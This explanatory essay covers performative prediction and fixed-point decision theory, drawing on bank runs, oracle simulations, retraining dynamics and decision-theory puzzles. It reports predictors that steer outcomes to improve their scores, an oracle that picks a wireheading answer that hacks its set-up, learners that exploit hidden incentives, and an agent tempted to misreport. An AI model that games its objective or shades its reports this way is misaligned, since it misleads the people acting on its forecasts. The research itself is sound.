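Caspar Oesterheld, Johannes Treutlein, Emery Cooper and Rubi Hudson proved a general version of this result in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. Their theorem assumes that the scoring rule is strictly proper and twice differentiable. It also assumes that the reaction function is smooth and drawn at random from a distribution spread out enough that no exact combination of value and slope has a positive probability. Under these conditions, the probability that any best-scoring prediction is also a fixed point is zero. The theorem covers only predictions that give every outcome a probability strictly between 0 and 1, so it doesn't apply to the bank's fixed point at 1.

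The problem can arise even with a single fixed point. For example, an event with the reaction function g(p) = 0.125 + 0.25p responds only weakly to the forecast. The function's only fixed point is 1/6, where the expected loss is about 0.139. But the expected loss L(p) simplifies to 0.125 + 0.5p², which is lowest at p = 0. The predictor therefore scores best by declaring the event impossible, even though it then happens one time in eight.

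The error in that example is the largest possible for influence of that strength. With the quadratic rule and two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues show that the error of a best-scoring report is at most the steepest slope of g multiplied by the report's distance from 1/2. A slope of 0.25 therefore allows an error of up to 0.125. In their simulations with straight-line reaction functions, the error reaches this bound for every slope up to 0.5. With steeper slopes the errors shrink, because the outcome's probability follows the report so closely that even an extreme report is nearly accurate.

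They also simulated predictions over five outcomes, using 1,000 randomly generated linear reaction functions, of which 948 gave a result within the time limit. The best-scoring report was on average 0.100 away from the true probabilities, measured as the straight-line distance between the two lists of numbers, and 0.152 away from the fixed point. In a quarter of cases, the distance from the true probabilities exceeded 0.138. These errors depended more on the position of the fixed point than on the strength of the influence. The simulations are toy models, and nobody knows how strongly real forecasts would sway real events, but the results suggest that errors of five or ten percentage points don't require unusual conditions.

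For two outcomes and a known limit on the slope, Oesterheld and colleagues construct scoring rules that keep the best-scoring report as close to the truth as one likes. But these rules penalize the same mistake very unequally at different probabilities. By their formula, with slopes of up to 1 and a tolerance of 0.01, a small misreport near 2/3 is penalized about 130,000 times as heavily as one near 1/2. They prove that every rule this accurate has a similar imbalance, which would make it a poor training signal for a machine and an absurd payment scheme for a person. For three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

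Even a perfectly honest predictor would not be indifferent between fixed points. Under any strictly proper rule, the expected score of an accurate report is a convex function of the probability, so it is highest at one end of any range. Among accurate reports, the predictor therefore prefers either the highest or the lowest fixed point, never the middle one at 0.6. Which end it prefers can depend on a detail that is irrelevant to ordinary forecasting. Suppose the designers add a bonus of 1 whenever there is no run. The rule is still proper, because a forecaster without influence cannot affect the bonus by changing its report. But the expected scores for accurately announcing 0.2, 0.6 and 1 change from −0.16, −0.24 and 0 to 0.64, 0.16 and 0, so 0.2 becomes the best announcement. For a predictor with influence, the scoring rule works as a utility function over outcomes, even if its designers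 meant it only to measure accuracy.

### Three simplified oracles

Stuart Armstrong ran simulations that compare both kinds of predictor. His oracle, an AI system that only answers questions, announces a number x between −5 and 5, and the outcome is a number y whose average depends on x. The oracle's loss is the squared difference between x and y. The average of y equals x at two fixed points, −2 and 4. The fixed point at −2 is unstable because a small error there doubles, while the one at 4 is stable.

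The responses also vary randomly, by an amount that depends on the announcement. Announcements up to −2.5 produce no randomness. From there to 1, the standard deviation is 1, and beyond 1 it equals x. The fixed point at −2 therefore has an expected loss of 1, and the one at 4 has an expected loss of 16. An announcement of −2.5 is not a fixed point, but it does better than either because the response is then always −3, which gives a loss of 0.25. Armstrong also included a tiny region around 2.5 where the loss is zero. It represents wireheading, meaning an answer that gets a perfect score by hacking the set-up or tricking the people who read it.

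Two of his designs learn how their answers affect the score. The low-bandwidth oracle can give only whole numbers from −5 to 5. It spends 1,000 turns trying them all and then repeats the one with the lowest average loss. In 1,000 runs, it settled on −2 about half the time and on −3 the other half. Both have an expected loss of 1, but −3 is inaccurate because the response to it averages −4. The high-bandwidth oracle works the same way but can answer in steps of 0.1. It found −2.5 but then chose 2.5, the cheating answer. The two oracles have the same objective, and the low-bandwidth one avoided wireheading only because its permitted answers were coarser.

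Armstrong calls his third design deluded, because it doesn't represent its influence at all. It starts from a random number and then always announces the average of the responses so far. After 10,000 steps, 69.3 per cent of the runs had converged to 4, where the loss is highest, and the rest were stuck at the lower limit of −5, with a loss of 9. The proportions match the geography. The unstable fixed point at −2 divides the range, and 70 per cent of the range lies above it. The oracle's losses were even lower while it was still learning than after it had settled. (A fourth design, which forecasts what would happen if nobody saw its answer, is a way of avoiding the choice altogether.)

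### Retraining and the starting point

Most deployed models resemble the deluded oracle more than the other two. Engineers fit a model to recorded outcomes, release it, collect new outcomes and fit it again. In the bank example, this retraining works like the daily revision of forecasts, because a model fitted to the data that follow an announcement of p will forecast g(p).

| Rounds of retraining | Starting at 0.5 | Starting at 0.7 |
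|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0.485 | 0.715 |
| 5 | 0.406 | 0.794 |
| 10 | 0.288 | 0.912 |
| 20 | 0.203 | 0.997 |

On neither path does retraining favor the more predictable outcome. Starting at 0.5, it moves away from the perfect score at 1 and ends with a loss of 0.16. The starting point determines where retraining ends, and it usually comes from old data. Even with the same depositors today, a predictor could start at 0.05 and climb to 0.2 if it first learned from a quiet decade in which one bank in twenty suffered a run, or climb to 1 if it first learned from a crisis in which seven in ten did.

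*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) gave this subject its standard vocabulary. It distinguishes performative stability from performative optimality. A model is performatively optimal if no other model would do better when each is judged on the data it would itself bring about. All three of the bank's fixed points are performatively stable, but only the one at 1 is optimal.

A stable model and an optimal one can differ even when each is unique. In the paper's example, a forecaster sees a sign X, which is +1 or −1, and forecasts heads with probability ½ + θX. The coin then lands heads with probability ½ + μX + εθX, where ε measures the forecast's influence. The stable choice is θ = μ/(1 − ε), and the optimal one is θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ = 0.1, ε = 0.2 and X = +1, the stable forecaster forecasts 62.5 per cent, which is exactly right. The optimal forecaster forecasts 66.7 per cent,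 but the true chance is 63.3 per cent. It exaggerates for the same reason that the bank's predictor understates a small risk: making the outcome more predictable improves its score by more than the inaccuracy worsens it.

*Performative Prediction* also proves that retraining converges if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, it curves upwards everywhere without sudden changes) and the data don't react too strongly to the model. For squared error and a single probability, the slope of g must stay between −1 and 1. Retraining then converges quickly to the only stable point. The bank's slope reaches 1.16 at the tipping point, so the guarantee doesn't apply. It also couldn't show which of several stable points retraining selects, because it covers only cases with one.

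Without the condition, retraining may never settle. With the road builders who defeat every map, for example, it alternates between 1 and 0 forever. Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, made retraining converge in a broader class of problems by also using data from earlier rounds. If g(p) = 1 − p, for instance, a forecaster who starts at 0.9 and uses only the latest data alternates between 0.9 and 0.1, but one who averages the last two rounds approaches 0.5. Using earlier data helps retraining settle, but it adds no reason to prefer one end point over another.

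Researchers disagree about whether stopping at a stable point is a fault. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) treats it as one, because a stable model can have a much higher loss than an optimal model. The paper identifies conditions under which an algorithm can directly minimise the performative risk, which is the loss on the data the model itself brings about. Oesterheld and colleagues see stopping at a stable point as an advantage, because stable predictions are honest and optimal ones usually are not. The disagreement is about what the loss represents. If it captures everything the decision-maker cares about, steering the data to reduce it is good management. In the bank example, the loss measures only forecasting error, so minimising it directly causes the bank to fail.

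### Stopping the gradient

Engineers can build the indifference into a single training run. The full slope of the expected loss is

L′(p) = 2(p − g(p)) + g′(p)(1 − 2p).

The first part is the gain from matching the outcome more closely, and the second is the gain from changing it. Stop-gradient training removes the second part by treating the outcome as a constant when it computes the correction. The first part is zero at every fixed point. At 0.2, the full slope pushes the announcement down towards 0.035, while the stop-gradient slope leaves it unchanged. Small stop-gradient steps end at the same point as retraining.

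Ordinary supervised learning usually does this by default. The algorithm compares the forecast with a stored outcome, which doesn't change when the model's weights change. Oesterheld and colleagues reach similar results for prediction markets in which each trader has little weight, and for forecasters who aim for low regret, meaning that they do almost as well as they could have against the outcomes that occurred. They suggest that such systems could be safer than score-maximisers because no goal guides the choice of fixed point. This is an advantage if the danger is a predictor that searches for ways to make the world predictable, but it doesn't protect the depositors from an unlucky starting point.

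The same process can occur without retraining. The essay *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* describes operators who repeatedly ask a predictor the same question. Each time, the predictor's data include its previous answer and people's likely response to it, so the answer keeps changing until it stabilizes. Two predictors that receive each other's forecasts can also reach stable answers this way, even if neither has a model of itself.

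The essay describes a predictor that simulates itself, with each simulated copy simulating another. Suppose the innermost copy runs out of computing power and crashes. The copy above it forecasts what would happen if no answer were given, the next copy forecasts the response to that forecast, and so on up to the top. Each further layer applies the reaction function once more, much like a round of retraining. With the bank's numbers, a chain that starts at 0.5 and has ten further layers would announce 0.288, which is not a fixed point. More computing power would bring the answer closer to 0.2, but only because the chain started below 0.6.

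### Accurate but uninformative predictions

The method in Perdomo's paper for learning correct predictions from observed reactions guarantees multicalibration, which means that forecasts match outcomes on average, both overall and within each of many groups and at each level of forecast. The remaining error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations. The method tolerates sudden jumps in the reaction, so it can handle a school that gives extra help to every student whose predicted chance of success falls below a cut-off.

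Perdomo then shows that this guarantee can be worth very little. Suppose an event has probability p + 0.01 after any forecast p up to 0.5, and p − 0.01 after any higher forecast. No single forecast is exactly right. A forecaster who tosses a coin to choose between 0.5 and a number just above it can come arbitrarily close to passing every test that compares forecasts with outcomes and varies smoothly with the forecast. Yet the squared error is about 0.25, the worst possible here, because the forecasts are always close to 0.5. A forecaster who always said 0 would be slightly wrong, since the event would happen one time in a hundred, but the squared error would be only 0.01.

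Perdomo concludes that a good predictor must steer the outcome as well as forecast it. The example supports this if all that matters is how well the forecast explains the outcome. Steering towards 0 is harmless when the event is an abstract coin, but the same advice would have the bank steer towards 1.

Calibration, like stability, doesn't determine which fixed point is chosen, so the details of an algorithm can settle it by accident. Perdomo uses an algorithm called K29, developed by Vladimir Vovk and colleagues, which keeps a weighted total of its past errors, each being the outcome minus the forecast. K29 first calculates this total for a forecast of 1, and forecasts 1 if the total is zero or more. In the bank example, there are no errors on the first day, so the total is zero and K29 announces 1. The run then happens, which makes the error zero and leaves the total at zero, so K29 announces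 1 on every later day. Its forecasts are perfectly calibrated throughout, but the bank is ruined because of how the algorithm handles an empty record.

### Do trained predictors steer?

An essay titled *Predictors as Agents* argued that machine-learning systems trained only to predict would come to behave like the score-maximiser. Its example is a model that watches an AI laboratory through a camera and learns to forecast what the camera will show. Once researchers consult its forecasts, the forecasts affect what happens, and a powerful enough model will learn this. Suppose Bob, who works there, suspects his colleague Alice of plotting against him. If the model predicts that Alice will denounce him, he spreads rumours about her and she does denounce him, whereas a prediction that she will support him leads him to make peace, and she supports him. According to the essay, the model would forecast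 whichever outcome was simpler to predict. In an extreme case, it might find a speech that makes everyone who hears it behave in some horribly predictable way.

The author later concluded that the argument was wrong. Suppose the model gives self-fulfilling story A a probability of 70 per cent and story B 30 per cent, and whichever one it outputs comes true. The new data then contain A 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent of the time, which is what the model already predicts. Training on these data may improve the model's account of the details within each story, but it does not systematically increase B's share, even if B is much easier to predict. The author expected the shares to stay the same or drift, probably towards A, and expected the model's learning bias to give more weight to simpler fixed points.

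A simple calculation supports the guess about drift. If the model adopts the shares in each finite batch of new data, those shares change by chance until one story reaches 100 per cent and the other is permanently lost. The probability that story A is the one that remains is 70 per cent, regardless of how predictable either story is.

The retraction is right about models trained to fit recorded outcomes, because the gradient stops at the data. The original argument still holds for models trained by reinforcement learning with accuracy as the reward. Reinforcement learning makes an output more frequent if it earned more than the average reward. If forecasts of B score better, B's share therefore grows, and nothing in the 70/30 example prevents this.

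The boundary between the two kinds of training is easy to cross by accident. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, distinguish between an incentive that is present, meaning some behaviour would improve the score, and one that the learning algorithm reveals, meaning a capable learner would come to act on it. They used very small tests to find which algorithms reveal a learner's incentive to change its own future data. In one test, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the right forecast for each is zero. But a forecast above 0.5 for one makes the other less variable on the next step, which lowers later losses.

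Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent did not exploit the loophole. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common way of tuning models in which many learners train in parallel and copies of the best 20 per cent regularly replace the worst 20 per cent. This moved the forecasts towards the loophole, especially when populations were large and replacement was frequent. The loss function was unchanged, and each learner still did not account for its influence on its data. But learners that happened to make their own data easier to predict scored better, so the outer process copied them.

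A second test shows that the outer process is not essential. The learner repeatedly plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. It is meant to maximize only the current reward, so it should always defect. Population-based training again produced cooperation. Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action from experience, also produced it in three out of five runs, without an outer process. Its current move usually matched its last one, so cooperating tended to coincide with the reward for having cooperated before, and the algorithm credited that reward to the current move.

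Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender trained to predict which articles users would click. With population-based training, it became accurate sooner, and users' interests and the mix of users changed faster. The extra change appeared only in learners with an accuracy above 60 per cent, which suggests that weaker ones could not exploit the incentive. The researchers tried to remedy this with context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that each one's influence benefits another. In the small tests, this reduced the behaviour to nearly normal levels in most cases, but it did not work well in the recommender. The experiments show that a change of training method can reveal the incentive, but because all of these learners were tiny, they don't show how strongly it would act in a large model.

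Rubi and Johannes point out in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that a model trained only on old records never sees a case in which its own prediction affected the outcome. A model that ignores its influence and one that exploits it would therefore make the same predictions in training and get the same loss, and would differ only after people began to act on the predictions. Rubi and Johannes would prefer a predictor that ignores every consequence of its answers, but they think training is unlikely to produce one by default, and they know of no training method that makes it more likely. They are more hopeful that training will by default produce a predictor that considers each answer without regard to later ones. Such a predictor would have no motive to make future data easier to predict, but it could still prefer an answer that makes the current question easier.

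### A fixed policy whose accuracy rose

A track record can also favour one prediction over another even when the predictor learns nothing. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) tested this with a version of Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle in which a person makes a choice that has already been predicted. Box A always contains one dollar. Box B contains three dollars if an AI system has predicted that the participant will take only Box B, and nothing if it has predicted that they will take both. The contents are fixed before the participant chooses, so taking both boxes always pays one dollar more than taking only Box B.

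In their fourth study, 201 people played five rounds and learned after each one what the AI had predicted. The AI predicted "only Box B" every time for about half of the participants and "both boxes" every time for the others, without doing any forecasting. Overall accuracy nevertheless rose from 50.7 per cent in the first round to 59.2 per cent in the last.

The whole improvement in accuracy came from the predictions of "both boxes". Among people who received them, the share who took only Box B fell to 30.6 per cent by the final round, so the predictions were right about 69 per cent of the time. The predictions of "only Box B" were right about half the time, with no significant trend.

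Naito and Shirado describe the pattern as consistent with a self-fulfilling prophecy. Ordinary learning probably explains much of it, since people who find Box B empty round after round have a reason to take the dollar in Box A as well. People who find it full get at least three dollars whatever they do, so they have less reason to change. No group played five rounds against a random device, so the study cannot separate the effect of the money from the effect of the AI's apparent authority. On either explanation, predicting "both boxes" emptied Box B and so helped create the conditions in which the prediction came true.

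Participants' estimates of the AI's accuracy stayed at about 58 per cent throughout, so they did not notice the improvement, but someone who looked only at the records would. An engineer who ran both policies for five rounds and kept the more accurate one would keep the policy that left Box B empty.

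## Letting the goal choose among self-fulfilling beliefs

If several predictions would each prove accurate once made, a designer can use the agent's goal to choose among them, so that the choice doesn't depend on a starting point or a detail of the scoring rule. Fixed-point decision theory (FixDT) works this way. Demski (2023) wrote up the theory in *FixDT* but credits the ideas mainly to Scott Garrabrant, who named it, and Sam Eisenstat. The motivating example is magic that works only for people who believe in it. Under FixDT, a person should believe in the magic if they want it to work and disbelieve in it if they want it to fail.

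### Beliefs as maps

An ordinary agent starts with a prior, a single probability distribution over everything that might happen. When beliefs are self-fulfilling, the prior already fixes the probability that the agent was supposed to choose. If it gives a bank run a probability of 1, the agent has adopted one of the three self-fulfilling beliefs without comparing it with the others. If it gives 0.2, the agent has been lucky. Either way, the prior doesn't include what would have happened if the agent had believed something else.

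FixDT therefore represents a belief as a map b from probability distributions to probability distributions, where b(p) is the agent's view of how likely things would be if it held p. In the bank example only one event matters, so p is a single number, and an agent that understands the depositors perfectly has b(p) = g(p). In general b can differ from g, because the agent may be wrong about how the world reacts to p. (Whether an agent can learn the right b is a separate problem.) An ordinary prior is the special case in which b returns the same distribution whatever p is.

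An agent that is unsure how the world reacts can take a weighted average of several maps. Suppose it gives a weight of 95 per cent to g and 5 per cent to the hypothesis that the bank is doomed whatever anyone predicts. Then b(p) = 0.95 × g(p) + 0.05, which exceeds p for every p below 1, so the only fixed point left is 1. If the 5 per cent goes instead to the hypothesis that depositors ignore the predictor and run with probability 0.2, the only fixed point left is 0.2. Such a small weight can remove the other fixed points because g(p) stays close to p between 0.2 and 1.

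Averaging can also combine partial knowledge. In Demski's example, one map adjusts any distribution so that event A has probability 1/5, changing as little else as possible. Another map rules out all cases in which only one of A and B occurs. Any average of the two maps has a fixed point at which both events have probability 1/5 and always occur together. This fixed point is unique if the agent doesn't rule out in advance that both events happen or that neither does. The relative weights matter only if the maps conflict.

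### The two constraints

FixDT places two requirements on the distribution p that the agent ends up with.

- **Epistemic constraint:** p must be a fixed point of the agent's belief, so b(p) = p.
- **Instrumental constraint:** among the fixed points, p must have the highest expected utility, calculated with p itself.

At the bank, the agent announces 0.2, which is, of the accurate predictions, the one that leaves the deposits worth the most. If an engineer swaps the agent's utilities, it announces 1 instead. A textbook belief module would give the same answer before and after the swap.

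Demski describes a news network with a similar policy. Its editors know that their reports about weak banks can start or prevent runs. They report as accurately as they can, and when more than one report would prove accurate, they choose the one that leads to the fewest runs.

The epistemic constraint is useless if no p satisfies it, so FixDT requires b to be continuous. Brouwer's theorem then guarantees at least one fixed point, though not necessarily a good one. Demski shows how this can fail without continuity, using a statement X that reads "My probability for this statement is below one half." If the agent gives X a probability of 0.3, then X is true and should have had a probability of 1. If the agent gives it 0.5 or more, X is false and should have had 0. The correct probability jumps from 1 to 0 at one half and never equals the one the agent gives, so there is no fixed point.

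Now suppose that b falls steeply but continuously, from 1 at p = 0.49 to 0 at p = 0.51. Between those values b(p) = (0.51 − p)/0.02, so b(0.5) = 0.5 and the agent can settle on 0.5. X is actually false when its probability is exactly one half, and an agent that knew its own probabilities exactly would notice. Demski accepts the approximation because b describes how the agent forms beliefs and need not match the objective facts. On this view, b is continuous because the agent's self-knowledge is limited. An agent that cannot tell whether its probability is 0.499 or 0.501 has no reason to leave 0.5.

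Arntzenius (2008), in *No Regrets*, needs continuity for a related theory and defends it differently. The difficult case is a predictor who pays you only if, when you finish deliberating, you are still uncertain what you will do. The payment would jump as your uncertainty reached zero. Arntzenius replies that the laws of nature are plausibly continuous, so no physical system could react that way. This defence is reasonable for depositors and predictors, but it doesn't help with X, whose truth depends on arithmetic and not on how a physical system reacts.

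### The price of honesty

The epistemic constraint costs the depositors money. An announcement of 0 implies that their deposits will be worth 100, but they end up worth 88. The honest announcement of 0.2 implies a value of 80, which is what the depositors receive. An agent that cared only about the value of the deposits would therefore misreport.

| What the predictor maximises | Announcement | Probability of a run | Value promised | Value delivered |
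|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected accuracy score | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Utility, among accurate announcements | 0.2 | 0.2 | 80 | 80 |
| Utility, among all announcements | 0 | 0.12 | 100 | 88 |

Honesty can lose the agent far more than eight points. If the agent thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the bank is doomed, its only fixed point is a certain run. FixDT therefore makes it announce one, which leaves the deposits worthless. By the agent's own estimate, announcing 0 would have left them worth 83.6.

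One reason to keep the epistemic constraint is that the instrumental constraint relies on it. FixDT ranks beliefs by an expected utility calculated with p, and that calculation is correct only if the event will actually have probability p. Without the epistemic constraint, the agent would pick the belief with the highest calculated utility, even if it was false. Suppose flood warnings lead people to repair a levee, so that a predicted flood probability of p produces an actual probability of 0.8 − 0.6p, and the town is worth 100 if it stays dry and 0 if it floods. A prediction of 0 has a calculated expected utility of 100, but it makes the actual probability of a flood 0.8, so the actual expected utility is 20. The only accurate prediction is 0.5, for which the calculated and actual expected utilities are both 50.

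A more careful agent could rank predictions by the outcomes they would produce. It would announce that a flood was certain, and the alarmed residents would reduce the risk to 20 per cent, leaving the town worth 80. But it must keep the correct figure of 20 per cent while it announces 100. In effect, it has an accurate private belief and treats the announcement as an ordinary action. The argument from correct calculation therefore supports holding accurate beliefs but doesn't require the agent to announce them.

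If the agent really believes what it announces, the false belief affects its other decisions too. Suppose someone offers to pay the bank's predictor 1 now if it agrees to pay them 100 in the event of a run. A predictor that believes a run is impossible accepts, and loses 11 on average. Including the deposits, it ends up with 77. It would have had 80 if it had believed the probability of a run was 0.2 and declined the contract.

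For announcements, the better argument is that the audience can correct for misreporting. Demski imagines that the news network's executives tell reporters to cut their forecasts of bank runs by 10 per cent to calm people. Viewers can notice the habit and add the 10 per cent back. Likewise, if depositors learn that the predictor takes 0.2 off its real estimate, they will read an announcement of 0 as 0.2, and the deposits will be worth 80 again. The function g describes people who trust the predictor, so a policy of misreporting would change g. Demski also asks why an agent would use probability theory if it no longer tries to make its numbers match events.

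Demski admits that the world corrects for such a bias in some cases but not others. In a single emergency, a predictor that depositors trust completely could still gain eight points by misreporting, and maximising expected utility gives it no reason not to. The designer adds the epistemic constraint as a separate commitment, and in cases like this one it conflicts with the goal.

### Actions without a list of actions

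So far the agent has chosen only what to believe. It could pass the chosen probabilities to an ordinary goal module, which would then choose an action, but the agent would then be making two decisions in sequence. Demski prefers to have it make only one, by treating actions as self-fulfilling beliefs.

Suppose engineers connect a robot's motor directly to the robot's probability p that the motor will turn on. The motor turns on if p is above 3/4 and stays off otherwise. An accurate b then returns 1 for every p above 3/4 and 0 for every other p, so the only fixed points are 0 and 1. A belief of 0.9 is not a fixed point because the motor would certainly turn on, and 0.5 is not one because the motor would certainly stay off. If turning the motor on takes the robot to its charger, which is worth 10, and staying put is worth 3, the instrumental constraint selects p = 1, and the motor turns on.

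This b has fixed points even though it is not continuous, since continuity guarantees a fixed point but is not required for one. If the motor's chance of turning on instead rises steadily from 0 at p = 0.74 to 1 at p = 0.76, b has a third fixed point at about 0.755, with a value of about 8.3. The robot still chooses 1. When utility depends only on whether the motor turns on, the value of an uncertain belief lies between the values of the two certain ones, so an uncertain belief can never be the single best choice. The same holds if the motor turns on with probability exactly p, although every p is then a fixed point, as in Greaves's Leap.

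The designer never gives the robot a list of possible actions. An action is anything in the world that responds to the robot's probabilities so that more than one belief about it would come true. Demski draws no line between an agent's body and the rest of the world, since a writer's fingers type what the writer expects them to, and troops go where their general expects. *Agents as webs of beliefs* (2026), an essay that builds on Demski's, extends the idea to elections. If people help a candidate because they can tell that the candidate sincerely expects to win, expecting to win is much like an action.

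Under FixDT, the woman reading in her chair adopts whichever expectation leads to the outcome she prefers. The essay points out that FixDT also allows for a familiar problem, in which people judge that an action would be best but don't do it because they don't expect themselves to act on their good ideas.

### How much separation is left

FixDT preserves part of the division between beliefs and goals. The map b contains no information about what the agent wants, so an engineer can replace the utility function without changing b. The map determines which beliefs are fixed points, and the agent uses its utility function to choose among them. Wishful thinking can therefore affect only which fixed point the agent chooses. In the bank example, the agent cannot announce 0.1, however much it values the deposits, because 0.1 is not a fixed point.

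But the agent has no final probability until it has consulted its goal. The textbook formula for expected utility takes probabilities as an input, whereas FixDT produces them as a result. Demski writes, "The decision lives inside the computation of probabilities." Before anyone specifies a goal, a FixDT agent's belief module can output the map b or the list 0.2, 0.6 and 1, but not a single probability of a run. The belief and goal modules can be separated as usual when the agent's beliefs don't affect the world, because b is then constant and the agent has only one option to rank.

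Other people can therefore no longer infer from differing forecasts that one agent has worse evidence or has used it badly. Two FixDT agents serving identical banks could have the same b and announce 0.2 and 1 because they want different things, and both would be right. Comparing their forecasts with events would show whether they respect the epistemic constraint, but it would not reveal a badly chosen goal, since the agent that wants its bank to fail would have a perfect record.

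### Deliberating one step at a time

The philosopher Brian Skyrms had already described another way in which goals can shape an agent's beliefs about its own actions. In his model, which Pacuit (2012) summarises in *Models of Strategic Reasoning*, a person choosing between several acts starts in a state of indecision, with a probability for each act. She calculates the expected utility of each act and compares it with that of her current state of indecision, the status quo. She then becomes somewhat more confident that she will do the acts that look better than the status quo, and recalculates. She doesn't choose the best act immediately because becoming more confident about what she will do may give her new information about its consequences.

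One version of the rule, called Nash dynamics, defines the covetability of an act A as the amount by which its expected utility exceeds that of the status quo, or zero if it doesn't. The new probability of A is then

P′(A) = (k × P(A) + cov(A)) / (k + Σ cov), with the sum taken over all the acts.

The constant k is an index of caution, and a higher k means slower changes. The process stops at a deliberational equilibrium, where the person's probabilities for her acts and her beliefs about the world no longer change. If the beliefs respond continuously, at least one equilibrium exists.

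Suppose a large depositor's friends can tell what she expects to do and will copy her, so that the probability of a run equals her credence q that she will withdraw. Counting her full deposit as 1, she gets 0.5 if she withdraws early. If she stays, she gets 1 without a run and nothing with one, which averages 1 − q. She starts at q = 0.6, with k = 1. Withdrawing is then worth 0.5, staying is worth 0.4, and the status quo is worth 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.46. The covetability of withdrawing is 0.5 − 0.46 = 0.04, so q rises to 0.64/1.04, or about 0.615. Each further step lowers the value of staying, and she becomes nearly certain that she will withdraw and get 0.5. If she had started at 0.4, q would have fallen to about 0.385 and then towards 0, and she would have kept her full deposit.

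A FixDT agent in her position compares the two end points. Being certain of staying is worth 1 and being certain of withdrawing is worth 0.5, so she stays, wherever her deliberation started. Skyrms's deliberator uses utility to decide which way to move at each step, but never to compare the end points.

The starting point can matter in less artificial models too. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, explains Skyrms's analysis of Newcomb's paradox for someone who treats her own choice as evidence about what the predictor did. This evidence weakens as she becomes surer of her choice, so deliberation has two stable end points. At one she is certain that she will take both boxes, and at the other she is almost, but never completely, sure that she will take only one. Her initial probability for each choice determines which end point she reaches.

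Arntzenius noticed this weakness and proposed a remedy that anticipates FixDT. In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius tentatively suggests that decision theory evaluates the credences a person has about their own actions at the end of deliberation, rather than the actions themselves, and admits that this view is odd. On this view, a rational person's credences must be in equilibrium. Schwarz observes that Skyrms sometimes talks in the same way, as if being undecided were simply having certain credences about what one will do. Because step-by-step deliberation can end at an equilibrium with less utility than another, Arntzenius adds that an ideally rational person is always in an equilibrium whose utility no other equilibrium exceeds.

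That rule resembles FixDT's two constraints, but the equilibria are different. In an example that Arntzenius takes from the philosopher Andy Egan, Johnny can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Pressing it is worth 10 to him if he isn't a psychopath and −100 if he is, and not pressing it is worth 0. He would be 90 per cent sure that he was a psychopath if he pressed it, and sure that he wasn't if he didn't. As Johnny becomes more inclined to press the button, he becomes more confident that he is a psychopath. Deliberation ends with him undecided, when he is about 10 per cent confident that he will press. His credence that he is a psychopath is then 1/11, so pressing and not pressing have the same expected value.

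Now suppose that Johnny follows FixDT, that he presses the button only if he strongly expects to, and that b reflects the same evidence about whether he is a psychopath. Being certain that he will press is worth 0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × 10 = −89, and being certain that he won't is worth 0, so he becomes certain that he won't. Skyrms's deliberator could not stay certain of this, because he would then also be sure that he wasn't a psychopath, and pressing would look worth 10. Skyrms requires that no act look better than the status quo, whereas FixDT requires only that the belief come true.

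FixDT's advantage over step-by-step deliberation requires more computation. *Agents as webs of beliefs* objects that a FixDT agent has to find all the fixed points of its beliefs before it can act. For the bank, this means solving one cubic equation. With only 20 yes-or-no events, p consists of more than a million probabilities, one for each combination of answers, and the agent has to search all the distributions over those combinations. The essay favours agents that adjust neighbouring beliefs a little at a time, but concedes that they might get stuck in a poor equilibrium because they can't jump to the best one.

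## Learning which beliefs fulfil themselves

A FixDT agent can choose the best self-fulfilling belief only from those it knows about. Designers could supply the list, for example by telling a robot that its motor responds to its probabilities. But Demski wants the robot to notice this, and anything else it controls, for itself, so it has to learn the map b from experience. This is difficult because an agent can keep a false map forever without making a bad prediction.

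### A false hypothesis with a perfect record

Suppose the bank's predictor doesn't know the reaction function g and has to learn it. This is harder than ordinary curve-fitting because, as Demski points out in *FixDT*, an agent observes events and not probabilities. After each announcement, the predictor sees only whether a run happens. A hundred announcements of 0.2 would show that runs follow about a fifth of them, but not how likely a run is after an announcement of 1. The predictor also can't choose its announcements freely, because FixDT restricts it to the fixed points of its own map.

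Demski supposes that b is a weighted average of several hypotheses, each a map, and that one of them is true. This should be the easiest case for learning. A hypothesis gains weight if it pulls the agent's probability towards what then happens. For example, if the agent gives an event a probability of 1/2, a hypothesis that maps 1/2 to 1/3 pulls that probability down, so it gains weight if the event doesn't happen.

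Now suppose that the only other hypothesis moves every probability halfway towards the bad fixed point. At the bank the bad fixed point is 1, so the false hypothesis is h(p) = (p + 1)/2. If the agent gives h a weight of w and the true map g the rest, then

b(p) − p = (1 − p) × [(1 − w)(p − 0.2)(p − 0.6) + w/2].

The right-hand side is zero at p = 1 for any w. The square bracket can be zero only if w is at most 2/27, or about 7.4 per cent. Any greater weight on the false hypothesis removes the other two fixed points.

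If the agent gives the false hypothesis h a weight of 5 per cent, it recovers. It announces the best fixed point of its map, about 0.283, and runs follow about 26 per cent of the time. This is close to what g predicts and far from the 64 per cent that h predicts, so h loses weight and the announcement moves towards 0.2. If h starts with a weight of 10 per cent, the map's only fixed point is 1. The agent announces a certain run and the run happens, but both hypotheses predicted it, so neither gains weight. The agent can repeat this with one bank after another while still giving the true hypothesis a weight of 90 per cent.

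According to Demski, the agent cannot reward a hypothesis for correctly identifying a fixed point, because a correct hypothesis proposes no correction there. It also cannot penalise a hypothesis for wrongly ruling out a fixed point, because the agent then never adopts the belief that was ruled out. Demski presents this as a reason for pessimism, not as a proof that learning is impossible.

### Probabilities as market prices

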